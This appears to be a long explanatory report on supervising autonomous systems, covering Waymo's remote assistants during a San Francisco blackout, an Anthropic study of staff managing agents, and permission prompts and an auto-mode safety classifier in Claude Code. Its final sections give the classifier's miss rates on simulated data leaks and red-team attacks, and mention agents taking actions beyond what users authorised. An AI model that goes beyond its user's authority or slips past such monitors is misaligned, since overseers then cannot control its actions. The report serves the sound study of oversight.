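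Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses a shared pool of remote assistants instead of assigning each assistant a group of cars to watch, according to its letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026). When a car requests help, the system matches it with an available assistant trained for that type of request. The assistant answers, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool.

In February 2026 Waymo had more than 3,000 vehicles and about 70 assistants on duty at any time, half of them in the United States and half in the Philippines. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, but some of the cars are always parked or charging, so distance driven is a better measure of the load. The fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that an assistant was on duty. If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, each assistant covered about 23 moving cars.

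The car's software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if the car could proceed safely without an answer. An assistant might check whether a passenger has left the car, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software still controls the car and can reject the advice. According to Waymo's letter, the software usually resolves the question itself before the assistant replies.

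Assistants cannot steer or brake. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of that letter they had used it only in training. A separate US team handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. Tesla, which answered the same inquiry, lets its operators take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

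These limits make a wrong answer less dangerous, but not harmless. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information, which its software could have rejected but did not.

The senator's office also found that all seven companies it questioned refused to say how often their vehicles receive human help. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate the assistants' utilisation. Waymo says the number of requests per mile has fallen considerably, and its plans depend on that decline continuing. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. With 20,000 cars and the same 70 assistants, each car would have only 15 per cent of the assistant time available to it in February.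 If demand per car stayed the same, Waymo would need about 470 assistants on duty.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

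The cars coped for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed down. Waymo (2026) says in a filing to California's utilities regulator that cars wait for an answer in these cases, so some stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

Over the day, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals but also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 per cent of those stops, the car drove on by itself. The count of stops includes those due to ordinary traffic jams and other causes, so it overstates the number of cars that were waiting for an assistant. Mobile phone networks also failed in places, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), though Waymo attributes the delays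 to the surge in requests.

In its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), San Francisco counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city thinks its count is too low because staff were busy with the emergency.

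The overload also affected emergency dispatchers, who had to call a special hotline when they wanted Waymo to move a car. Their 31 calls took two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Suspending the service did not end the trouble quickly, as the SFMTA received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm. New passengers could no longer book rides, but the cars already on the road still had to park or return to a depot.

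Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, who helped develop the waiting-time correction, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should set rules for remote assistance.

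### Why average demand is a poor guide

A large pool of assistants copes very well with unrelated requests, because when some cars need more help than usual, others need less, and the total varies little. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help every 30 minutes, and each answer takes 30 seconds. (These figures are invented, because Waymo publishes neither.) The fleet then sends 100 requests a minute and 70 assistants can answer 140, which gives a utilisation of 0.71. If any assistant can answer any request, the standard queueing model predicts that only about one request in 200 has to wait.

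A power cut affects hundreds of cars in the same way at once. If 829 of the cars are in the blackout and each start requesting help every five minutes, demand rises to 238 requests a minute, enough to keep 119 assistants fully occupied. With only 70 assistants, a car in the blackout drives for five minutes and then stands still for an average of about five and a half minutes while it waits for an answer. Cars in other cities wait just as long if they share the queue.

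If the surge lasts five hours, it raises the weekly average number of requests by only 4 per cent, so a company that set its staffing by that average would conclude that it had plenty of assistants. Researchers usually assume independence when they calculate fan-out, too. Crandall and Cummings (2007), for example, state that they assume the robots perform independent tasks.

According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to move particular cars first. An assistant who sees only one car's request at a time would struggle to work out the right order.

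Waymo's main response was to reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more context and lets them cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. It also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner than they did during the blackout, when nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension.

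At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo representatives also said they had improved surge staffing, but could not say how many people they had added. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) quotes a product director as saying that the company analyses demand in detail and can add assistants to match. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that the support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. According to SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, Waymo had also set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first, but declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars.

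Reducing requests is cheaper than keeping 49 extra assistants on duty for a rare blackout, and it works immediately across the fleet. But it removes a human check in the conditions that led Waymo to add one, so it is safe only if the software can handle dark junctions alone. It also works best for problems the company has already seen. An earthquake could block roads, damage bridges and leave people directing traffic by hand, all of which might prompt requests that a blackout marker would not prevent.

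Zoox, a rival owned by Amazon, has a more general safeguard. It tracks how busy its assistants are and, when they are overloaded, can bring in more staff and make fewer robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis resembles the cap on incoming work described in the first section. It doesn't depend on knowing why requests have risen, but it can't help cars that are already stuck. A separate California law covers the hotline and requires companies, from July 2026, to let emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

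### How far the comparison with software agents holds

Software agents can send correlated requests too. If a shared test server fails or a password expires, dozens of coding agents may stop within minutes and report the same problem. The engineer's usual workload is a poor guide to the size of such a surge. One repair to the server may resolve every request, but the engineer needs a tool that groups similar requests to avoid diagnosing the same fault repeatedly. The engineer can also pause the whole fleet without the risk of blocking emergency vehicles, which is a concern when robotaxis stop.

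Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Robotaxis do one job, and their questions fall into types that Waymo can train and certify people to answer. A coding agent might ask permission to delete a file and an hour later submit a redesign of the payment system. An average interaction time doesn't describe such a mixture well. Suppose nine requests in ten take one minute and the tenth takes an hour. The average is 6.9 minutes, and if agents work for 90 minutes between requests, the formula gives a fan-out of 14. But if their requests are evenly spaced, about two-thirds of the other agents will stop to wait during each hour-long review.

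An agent may also have no safe way to stop. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says a truck that gets no answer carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave both the old and new databases incomplete. But an agent editing a private copy of some code can stop at any point without harming anyone, which is safer than stopping a car. Whether an agent can stop safely depends largely on how people set up the task, so they can often create a safe stopping point before the agent starts.

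The biggest difference between overseeing robotaxis and overseeing AI agents is how much time and expertise each decision takes. Waymo's assistants usually need seconds to judge whether a junction is clear, and the company can hire and train more of them. Reviewing an agent's security fix or mathematical proof may take hours or days, and extra call-centre staff would not help. A surge in requests that a taxi company would clear in an evening could therefore leave the agents' reviewers with a backlog of months.

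Neglect time is also harder to establish for such work. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot may appear to be approaching its target quickly while driving into a dead end. That mistake becomes obvious when the vehicle has to turn round, but a software agent can build on a wrong assumption for hours, pass its tests and never ask for help. Its neglect time ended when it made the mistake, but the operator may not find out until somebody reads the work.

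## Anthropic's study of its own staff

Robotaxi companies refuse to say how often their vehicles need human help, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published similar figures about its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened as employees began to direct several agents at once. The four researchers, who work for Anthropic, interviewed 17 employees and used employment records, logs of AI use, counts of output in different jobs, staff surveys, Slack messages, calendars and interviewers' notes on job candidates.

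박정환 (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a detailed Korean summary of the study's methods, points out that Anthropic published totals and charts but no raw data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results. The study appeared in October 2026, when a possible stock market listing gave the company a motive to make Claude look powerful. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), the Guardian said that the listing could come as soon as November, and researchers who spoke to the newspaper questioned the study's motives and framing. The company's motive is a good reason to be wary of the output figures, which make its product look good. It is a weaker reason to doubt that staff struggle to keep up with their agents, though this finding also makes the agents look fast.

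### Six agent hours for every human hour

By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions, which employees start and direct themselves, ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked. In research departments the ratio was 19 to 1. Wilmers and colleagues added up the running time of all these agents, including the helper agents that some of them started, and left out any wait longer than 30 minutes. They assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week rather than measuring actual hours.

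An average employee's agents therefore ran for 240 hours a week, six times a 40-hour work week. If employees actually worked 55 hours, the ratio would be 4.4 to 1. If waits shorter than 30 minutes count as running time, agents were idle for some of the 240 hours. 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) explains that the ratio measures time and not output, so three agents that each run for an hour count as three hours, whatever they produce.

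Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, reports that engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to code) as in December 2025. Contracts per legal employee rose 3.1-fold and deals per salesperson 1.7-fold. Anthropic's business was growing quickly, which could explain some of these increases, so the researchers also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not, and found that output jumped after adoption. But engineers chose when to adopt, and those who expected to write a lot of code may have adopted first.

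To check whether quality had fallen, the researchers also compared agent-written and hand-written code that the same person committed in the same month to the same part of the codebase. They found no difference in how often engineers later deleted or reversed it. This is reassuring, but the comparison counts only faults that somebody noticed. And if commits rise fivefold while the share of bad ones stays the same, engineers have five times as many bad commits to find.

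### Agents that wait for a person

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that agents spent about 80 per cent of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for human input. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck for agent output.

They may be right, but the 80 per cent figure does not prove it. An agent is idle 80 per cent of the time if it works for two minutes and then waits eight minutes while its only user reads the answer, or if it works for two hours in the evening and then waits eight hours while its user sleeps. Nobody is overloaded in either case. 박정환 mentions the 30-minute cut-off only for the count of agent hours, so the waiting figure may include lunches, nights and sessions that people forgot to close.

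If overload were the only cause, the engineer would need a much larger fleet for 80 per cent of the agents to be idle, at least with tasks as long as those in the first section's example. One reviewer in that example can keep at most 15 agents working, so the engineer would need about 75. With tasks of a few minutes, a dozen agents could be enough.

It is also unclear how much idle agents matter. Hochstein (2026) observes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A company pays no salary to an idle agent, and the delay matters only if somebody needs the result soon. A company that treats idle agents as waste will press its staff to answer faster, and the easiest way to answer faster is to read less. One employee told the researchers of an "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible".

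### How long it would take to read everything

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The estimate assumes 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

reading hours = output tokens × 0.75 ÷ 250 ÷ 60

The table shows the results for one person's agents over a week, using the hours Hochstein takes from the study. The other columns follow from the same assumptions.

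| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Words | Share a person could read in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 180,000 | 100% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 390,000 | 100% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 645,000 | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 6.4 million | 9% |

A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer who never slept could read about 40 per cent of the output.

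Nobody needs to read everything the agents write. Much of it consists of notes, commands and abandoned drafts, which the developers in the Microsoft interviews rarely looked at. But if one-twentieth of the engineering output is finished work that somebody should check, reading it would still take 21 hours a week at 250 words a minute, a normal speed for ordinary prose. An engineer looking for faults in unfamiliar code might read at a quarter of that speed and need 85 hours a week.

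A year earlier, in August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20 per cent of their work to Claude. They described working closely with the model and checking its output, especially when the stakes were high. Models have improved considerably since then, which may justify lighter checking. But engineers who produce this much text must now be relying on tests, summaries and other agents for most of it, whether or not that is justified.

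### Meta-work

Employees responded with what the researchers call meta-work, the work of managing agents. It includes writing instructions for agents, planning jobs for several agents at once, and building monitors that show what the agents are doing. The share of meta-work rose from 10 to 22 per cent between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

Press accounts disagree about what the 22 per cent measures. Bot Mutiny describes it as a share of employees' time, while Quiroz-Gutierrez and Dominguez describe it as a share of interactive Claude sessions. The method supports the second reading, since an automatic classifier labelled 2,000 one-line chat summaries as either meta-work or the job itself, which gives a share of chats rather than hours. If 22 sessions in 100 are meta-work and each takes five minutes of a person's attention, while the other 78 take 15 minutes each, meta-work takes up less than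 9 per cent of the time. It could also take up far more than 22 per cent, since the count leaves out any planning or checking that people do without Claude.

Other evidence suggests that jobs are changing. *The Missing Junior* (Token Runner, 2026) reports that when Anthropic asked staff in April 2026 how AI had changed their daily work, a fifth of the answers described a move from doing the work to "managing Claudes". The number of written standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. These instructions save attention, but somebody has to notice when two conflict or one goes out of date.

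Several employees built agents to deal with other agents. One engineer has an AI assistant that screens requests from the other agents. Another ran a performance review of a team of agents to find where their communication had gone wrong. Others have one agent review another's output. An executive assistant built an agent that manages calendars and sorts email, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

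Screening is useful because agents are bad at showing which requests are urgent. One engineer compared them to children, who can sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. Hochstein connects this with a long-standing problem in designing automation, that a good teammate needs some idea of what the other person is doing and trying to achieve. An agent usually knows that its own task has stopped, but not that the engineer is repairing a live service or that eleven other agents are also waiting.

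A reliable ranking would shorten the wait for urgent requests without adding reviewing time. In the queueing model, with twelve agents and the first section's assumptions, a request waits an average of 24 minutes before the engineer starts on it. If one request in ten is urgent and the engineer always takes those first, urgent requests wait about 5 minutes and the rest about 26. If agents mark everything as urgent, the average wait for every request returns to 24 minutes. A screening agent can restore the ranking, but only if it has information about the engineer's priorities, and its mistakes are hard to see because the urgent requests it ranks too low are at the back of the queue.

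Meetings take up some of the same hours. The median employee spends 20 per cent more time in them than a year ago, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16 per cent more. The company's growth explains some of this. The researchers also suspect that engineers now spend more time on strategic questions, which people have to discuss.

### Fewer junior engineers

Junior employees made up 27 per cent of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and 9 per cent by mid-2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 per cent. In non-technical departments, they remained about a quarter of hires.

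These are shares, and the company tripled in size in a year. A firm that hired 27 juniors among 100 engineers one year and 27 among 300 the next would show the same fall while hiring just as many juniors. But in January, the teams that used Claude most began to talk about needing fewer juniors. One employee said that Claude's effect on performance engineers, who make software run faster, "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". By April 2026, engineering and research teams had made junior hiring a lower priority. In a survey that month, which Token Runner quotes, roughly one in three managers in machine learning and one in five in software engineering reported that AI had led them to hire fewer people.

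The researchers used a classifier to analyse interview notes on several thousand people hired since 2024 and find out what managers now look for. Comments on technical candidates' autonomy and judgement increased the most, while domain expertise became a smaller part of the assessment. One manager quoted by Dominguez wanted people who could move between fields because models are strong in some and weak in others. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, co-founder Jack Clark says the company hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

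This fits the economic argument that judgement gains value as execution gets cheaper, but what interviewers write in their notes may differ from what they test. Hochstein doubts that the company interviews for judgement separately, and expects that interviewers infer it from the usual coding and design exercises. Judgement may also be hard to separate from domain expertise. In the 2025 study, a security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior. Someone with good general judgement but no security background might well have approved it.

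The slowdown in junior hiring could leave too few experienced engineers in the next generation. Catalini and colleagues' model predicts this shortage, and Hochstein makes the same point about the whole software industry. Wilmers and colleagues list what Anthropic does for its staff, including share ownership, an early warning system for jobs at risk and moves to new roles, but concede that "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires". A single company can avoid the problem for years by hiring experienced people from other companies, so it has little reason to train its own, and the shortage appears only when most companies do the same.

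### Whether supervisors lose their skill

Experienced people may also get worse at the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where automatic controls had taken over the routine work and people were left to monitor the controls and step in when something went wrong.

Bainbridge argued that this makes the remaining human job harder. Operators who only watch lose their skills through lack of practice, yet they have to take over in unusual conditions, which require more skill than normal running. People are also poor at watching for rare events, and they cannot easily check a machine that was installed because it makes better or faster decisions than they do. She added that the first generation of monitors may do well because they learned the work by hand, so their performance is a poor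 guide to how their successors will do. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

In the 2025 study, several Anthropic employees worried that they would lose the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code, and so become worse at supervising Claude. One senior employee noticed that junior colleagues were bringing fewer questions because they asked Claude instead. These accounts do not measure any change in skill.

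The measurements come from a separate experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), who are also connected with Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant, and then quizzed them. Those with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, the skill a reviewer of agents needs most. The assistant saved only about two minutes, a difference that was not statistically significant.

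How people use the AI seems to matter. In that experiment, participants who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who had the assistant write the code, but participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) provides firmer evidence from a larger trial, in which nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics. Pupils who had used an ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it than pupils who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

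Both trials concern people learning something new. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examines experienced specialists. Doctors at four Polish centres found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4 per cent of those they later performed without it. This is the closest match to Bainbridge's concern, but it is not a trial, and a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

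Together, these results make it likely that people learn less when AI does the work for them, and suggest that established skills can fade too. They do not show what happens to someone who reviews agents' work all day. A reviewer gets some practice by forming an opinion before reading the agent's explanation, but much less by approving changes because the tests pass.

### Evidence from other companies

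Anthropic is an unusual employer because it has early access to its own models and its staff are keen to use them. A month after the workforce study, three of its four researchers published Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews at 58 other companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs around it.

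According to *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026), the companies included law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking companies. Contractors, especially those abroad, lost work first. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, highlights one approach, moving people towards tasks that AI cannot yet do, and a warning that workers can feel watched when their leaders push AI on them.

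The interviews make it less likely that the fall in junior hiring at Anthropic is limited to AI developers. But all 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, and the researchers chose them for variety rather than representativeness. Firms that had tried agents and given up would not appear. The interviews also cannot show whether reviewers are keeping up, because that requires records of when work arrived and when someone approved it.

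Some software vendors have such records. Faros AI, which sells tools that track engineering teams, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers at its customers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for review. These pull requests spent 91 per cent longer in review and were, on average, more than twice as large.

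If nearly twice as many changes arrive and each stays in review nearly twice as long, about 3.8 times as many are open at any moment (1.98 × 1.91), so a reviewer who had five open changes would have 19. Review time here includes waiting, so reviewers may not have spent longer reading. The changes were also larger, which could account for much of the delay even without a queue. Faros AI profits when companies worry about bottlenecks, and the teams that adopted AI most eagerly may have differed from the rest in other ways. The data are from 2025, when developers still wrote much more of their code by hand.

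## Permission prompts in coding agents

A permission prompt stops a coding agent in the middle of a task until somebody answers, whereas a pull request reaches its reviewer after the work is finished. A stopping point like the permission prompt is called an approval gate.

### How an agent asks for permission

A coding agent acts by requesting operations, one at a time, from the program that runs it. An operation might be reading a file, editing a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer, for example to install a library or delete a folder). The program checks each request against a set of rules. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, Claude Code's manual mode lets the agent read project files freely, but stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. The user sees the proposed action and can allow it, reject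 it or tell the program not to ask about that kind of action again.

The number of prompts grows in proportion to the fleet:

prompts per hour = agents × actions per agent per hour × share of actions that need permission

Suppose each agent takes 60 actions an hour and a third of them need permission. Each agent then sends 20 prompts an hour, so the engineer's twelve agents send 240, or one every 15 seconds. At five seconds each, answering them takes 20 minutes of every hour. At 30 seconds each, which is little time to work out what an unfamiliar command would do, one hour's prompts would take two hours to answer. Successive prompts may also come from different agents, so the engineer has to remember what each one was doing.

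Permission prompts may not help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run an installation script shows the script's name but not what it will do.

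### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

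Users who approve 97 per cent of permission requests could still be reviewing them carefully. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects only dangerous requests will approve 99.9 per cent. Anthropic suspects that users click through permission prompts by reflex, noting that the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. But people have opinions about plans, and rejecting one is the normal way to ask for changes. The higher rejection rate for plans shows that users engage with some requests, but measuring how many dangerous commands they miss would require a test that includes dangerous commands.

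### From approving each step to watching

People supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more. They did so in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

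A change in how users supervise agents could explain both of these trends, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose an agent is about to edit the wrong file. A user who approves every step can reject the edit at the prompt without interrupting the agent. A user with automatic approval switched on can catch the same mistake only by noticing it and stopping the agent, which counts as an interruption. Anthropic therefore suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

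Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support this reading. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent, and Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Users already had enough help in 7 per cent, wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7 per cent, and had changed requirements in 5 per cent. Stopping a dangerous action does not appear as a separate common reason.

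An average interruption rate can also hide differences among experienced users. If they interrupted 5 per cent of turns in the 40 per cent of sessions with automatic approval and 12 per cent in the rest, their overall rate would still be about 9 per cent, but those using automatic approval would interrupt no more often than beginners. Anthropic adds that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings start new users on manual approval. The Decoder read the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones.

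Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found no sign that those who gave agents more autonomy were replacing approval with other forms of control. These developers tended to approve actions without close review more often, and none of 110 comparisons linked greater autonomy to the use of a safeguard. While 57 per cent of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, only 20 per cent logged or audited its actions.

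Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewing only the code leaves a serious gap, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 per cent, compared with 43 per cent). This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents, though the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. These findings rely on developers' own accounts, from a sample that was not designed to be representative.

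Watching also suits a single agent better than a fleet. Half of all turns in Claude Code last less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. While an engineer watches one of twelve agents, the other eleven run unwatched.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue builds up over many similar requests, but automation bias can affect the first one. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow its bad advice.

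*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments showing that people monitor a machine less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. In one flight simulation, participants missed many more failures of an automatic engine monitor when they also had to steer and manage fuel than when monitoring was their only job. The review found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either. An engineer supervising twelve agents always has competing tasks, so telling the engineer to be more careful is unlikely to help much.

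More recently, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth to 0.79 in the latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient.

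Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, since a reviewer who had only learned to trust agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. This argument is not quite convincing, because the agents received updates during the study and better code needs fewer comments. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they could not tell whether reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more or had become less careful.

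Anthropic's experiment avoids this problem because the correct response to the prompt was known. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

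The decline fits approval fatigue, though each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Fatigue explains the smaller part of the failure, since 83 per cent of testers approved the command early on, before they had much chance to get tired. They were working in an unfamiliar test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Developers protecting their own files would probably do better, though how much better is unknown. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners who use agents at work also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

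### Shortcuts in checking finished work

Developers show similar habits when they review an agent's finished code. In the Microsoft interviews, they often relied on the plan or on passed tests instead of reading the code. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a "complete black box" and let the agent rewrite it whenever requirements changed.

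This works only as well as the tests do. If an agent misreads a request for a 10 per cent discount as a $10 discount and writes a test that expects $10 off, the test will pass. Even a good test of the discount will not show that the agent also deleted somebody's files.

Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed. This helps catch random mistakes, but two agents can misread an ambiguous request in the same way. Others watched for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Repeated corrections added to the reviewing, because an agent asked to fix one fault might change other parts of the code, so the developer felt obliged to check everything again.

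The developers did not use these shortcuts everywhere. One read and approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, because colleagues relied on knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair when nobody has time to read everything. The danger is that a developer may get used to the shortcuts on prototypes and then use them on production code.

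### What auto mode does

Anthropic responded by asking people for permission much less often. It introduced auto mode in March 2026 and began making it the default in August. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, judges many of the actions that used to produce a prompt.

The program first applies the user's own rules. It then allows most actions that only read information and most edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. The classifier checks most of the remaining actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the original classifier received the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent could not use them to lead it to a bad decision. A fast first stage flagged anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecked only the flagged actions.

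By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data outside the project, releasing software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk, changing access permissions and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the classifier blocked the agent's attempt to assign a role with full administrative control.

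After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route. A person still decides in several situations:

- The user has written a rule that requires a prompt for that action.
- A connected tool requires the user's own consent.
- The agent tries for the first time to read files outside the project.
- The classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in total, after which ordinary prompts return.

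Many large fleets run unattended, so there may be nobody to prompt. In that case, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues working. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep going rather than ask clarifying questions. This reduces interruptions but gives people fewer chances to guide the agent. On complex tasks in the February study, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

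### Errors per 10,000 actions

A classifier can let a harmful action through or stop a harmless one. Anthropic has published rates for both errors, including results on simulated attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company.

| What Anthropic tested | Error | Rate | Per 10,000 such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents (March) | Harmless action stopped | 0.4% | 40 |
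| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted (March) | Harmful action allowed | 17% | 1,700 |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data (March) | Harmful action allowed | 5.7% | 570 |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers (August) | Harmful action allowed | 11% | 1,100 |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements (August) | Harmful action allowed | 7% | 700 |

The 17 per cent miss rate is the most relevant to everyday work but also the least certain, because it is based on only 52 examples. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action.

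The rates for harmful actions apply to 10,000 harmful actions, but real work contains far fewer. Anthropic does not publish the proportion of actions that are harmful, so the next table assumes three possible proportions and uses the March rates of 17 and 0.4 per cent.

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions stopped | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
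| 1 | 0.17 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, five out of six blocks are false alarms. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to make one more attempt, and the user doesn't have to do anything. But users can review recent blocks and approve them, and someone who finds that most were mistakes may start approving blocked actions by reflex as well.

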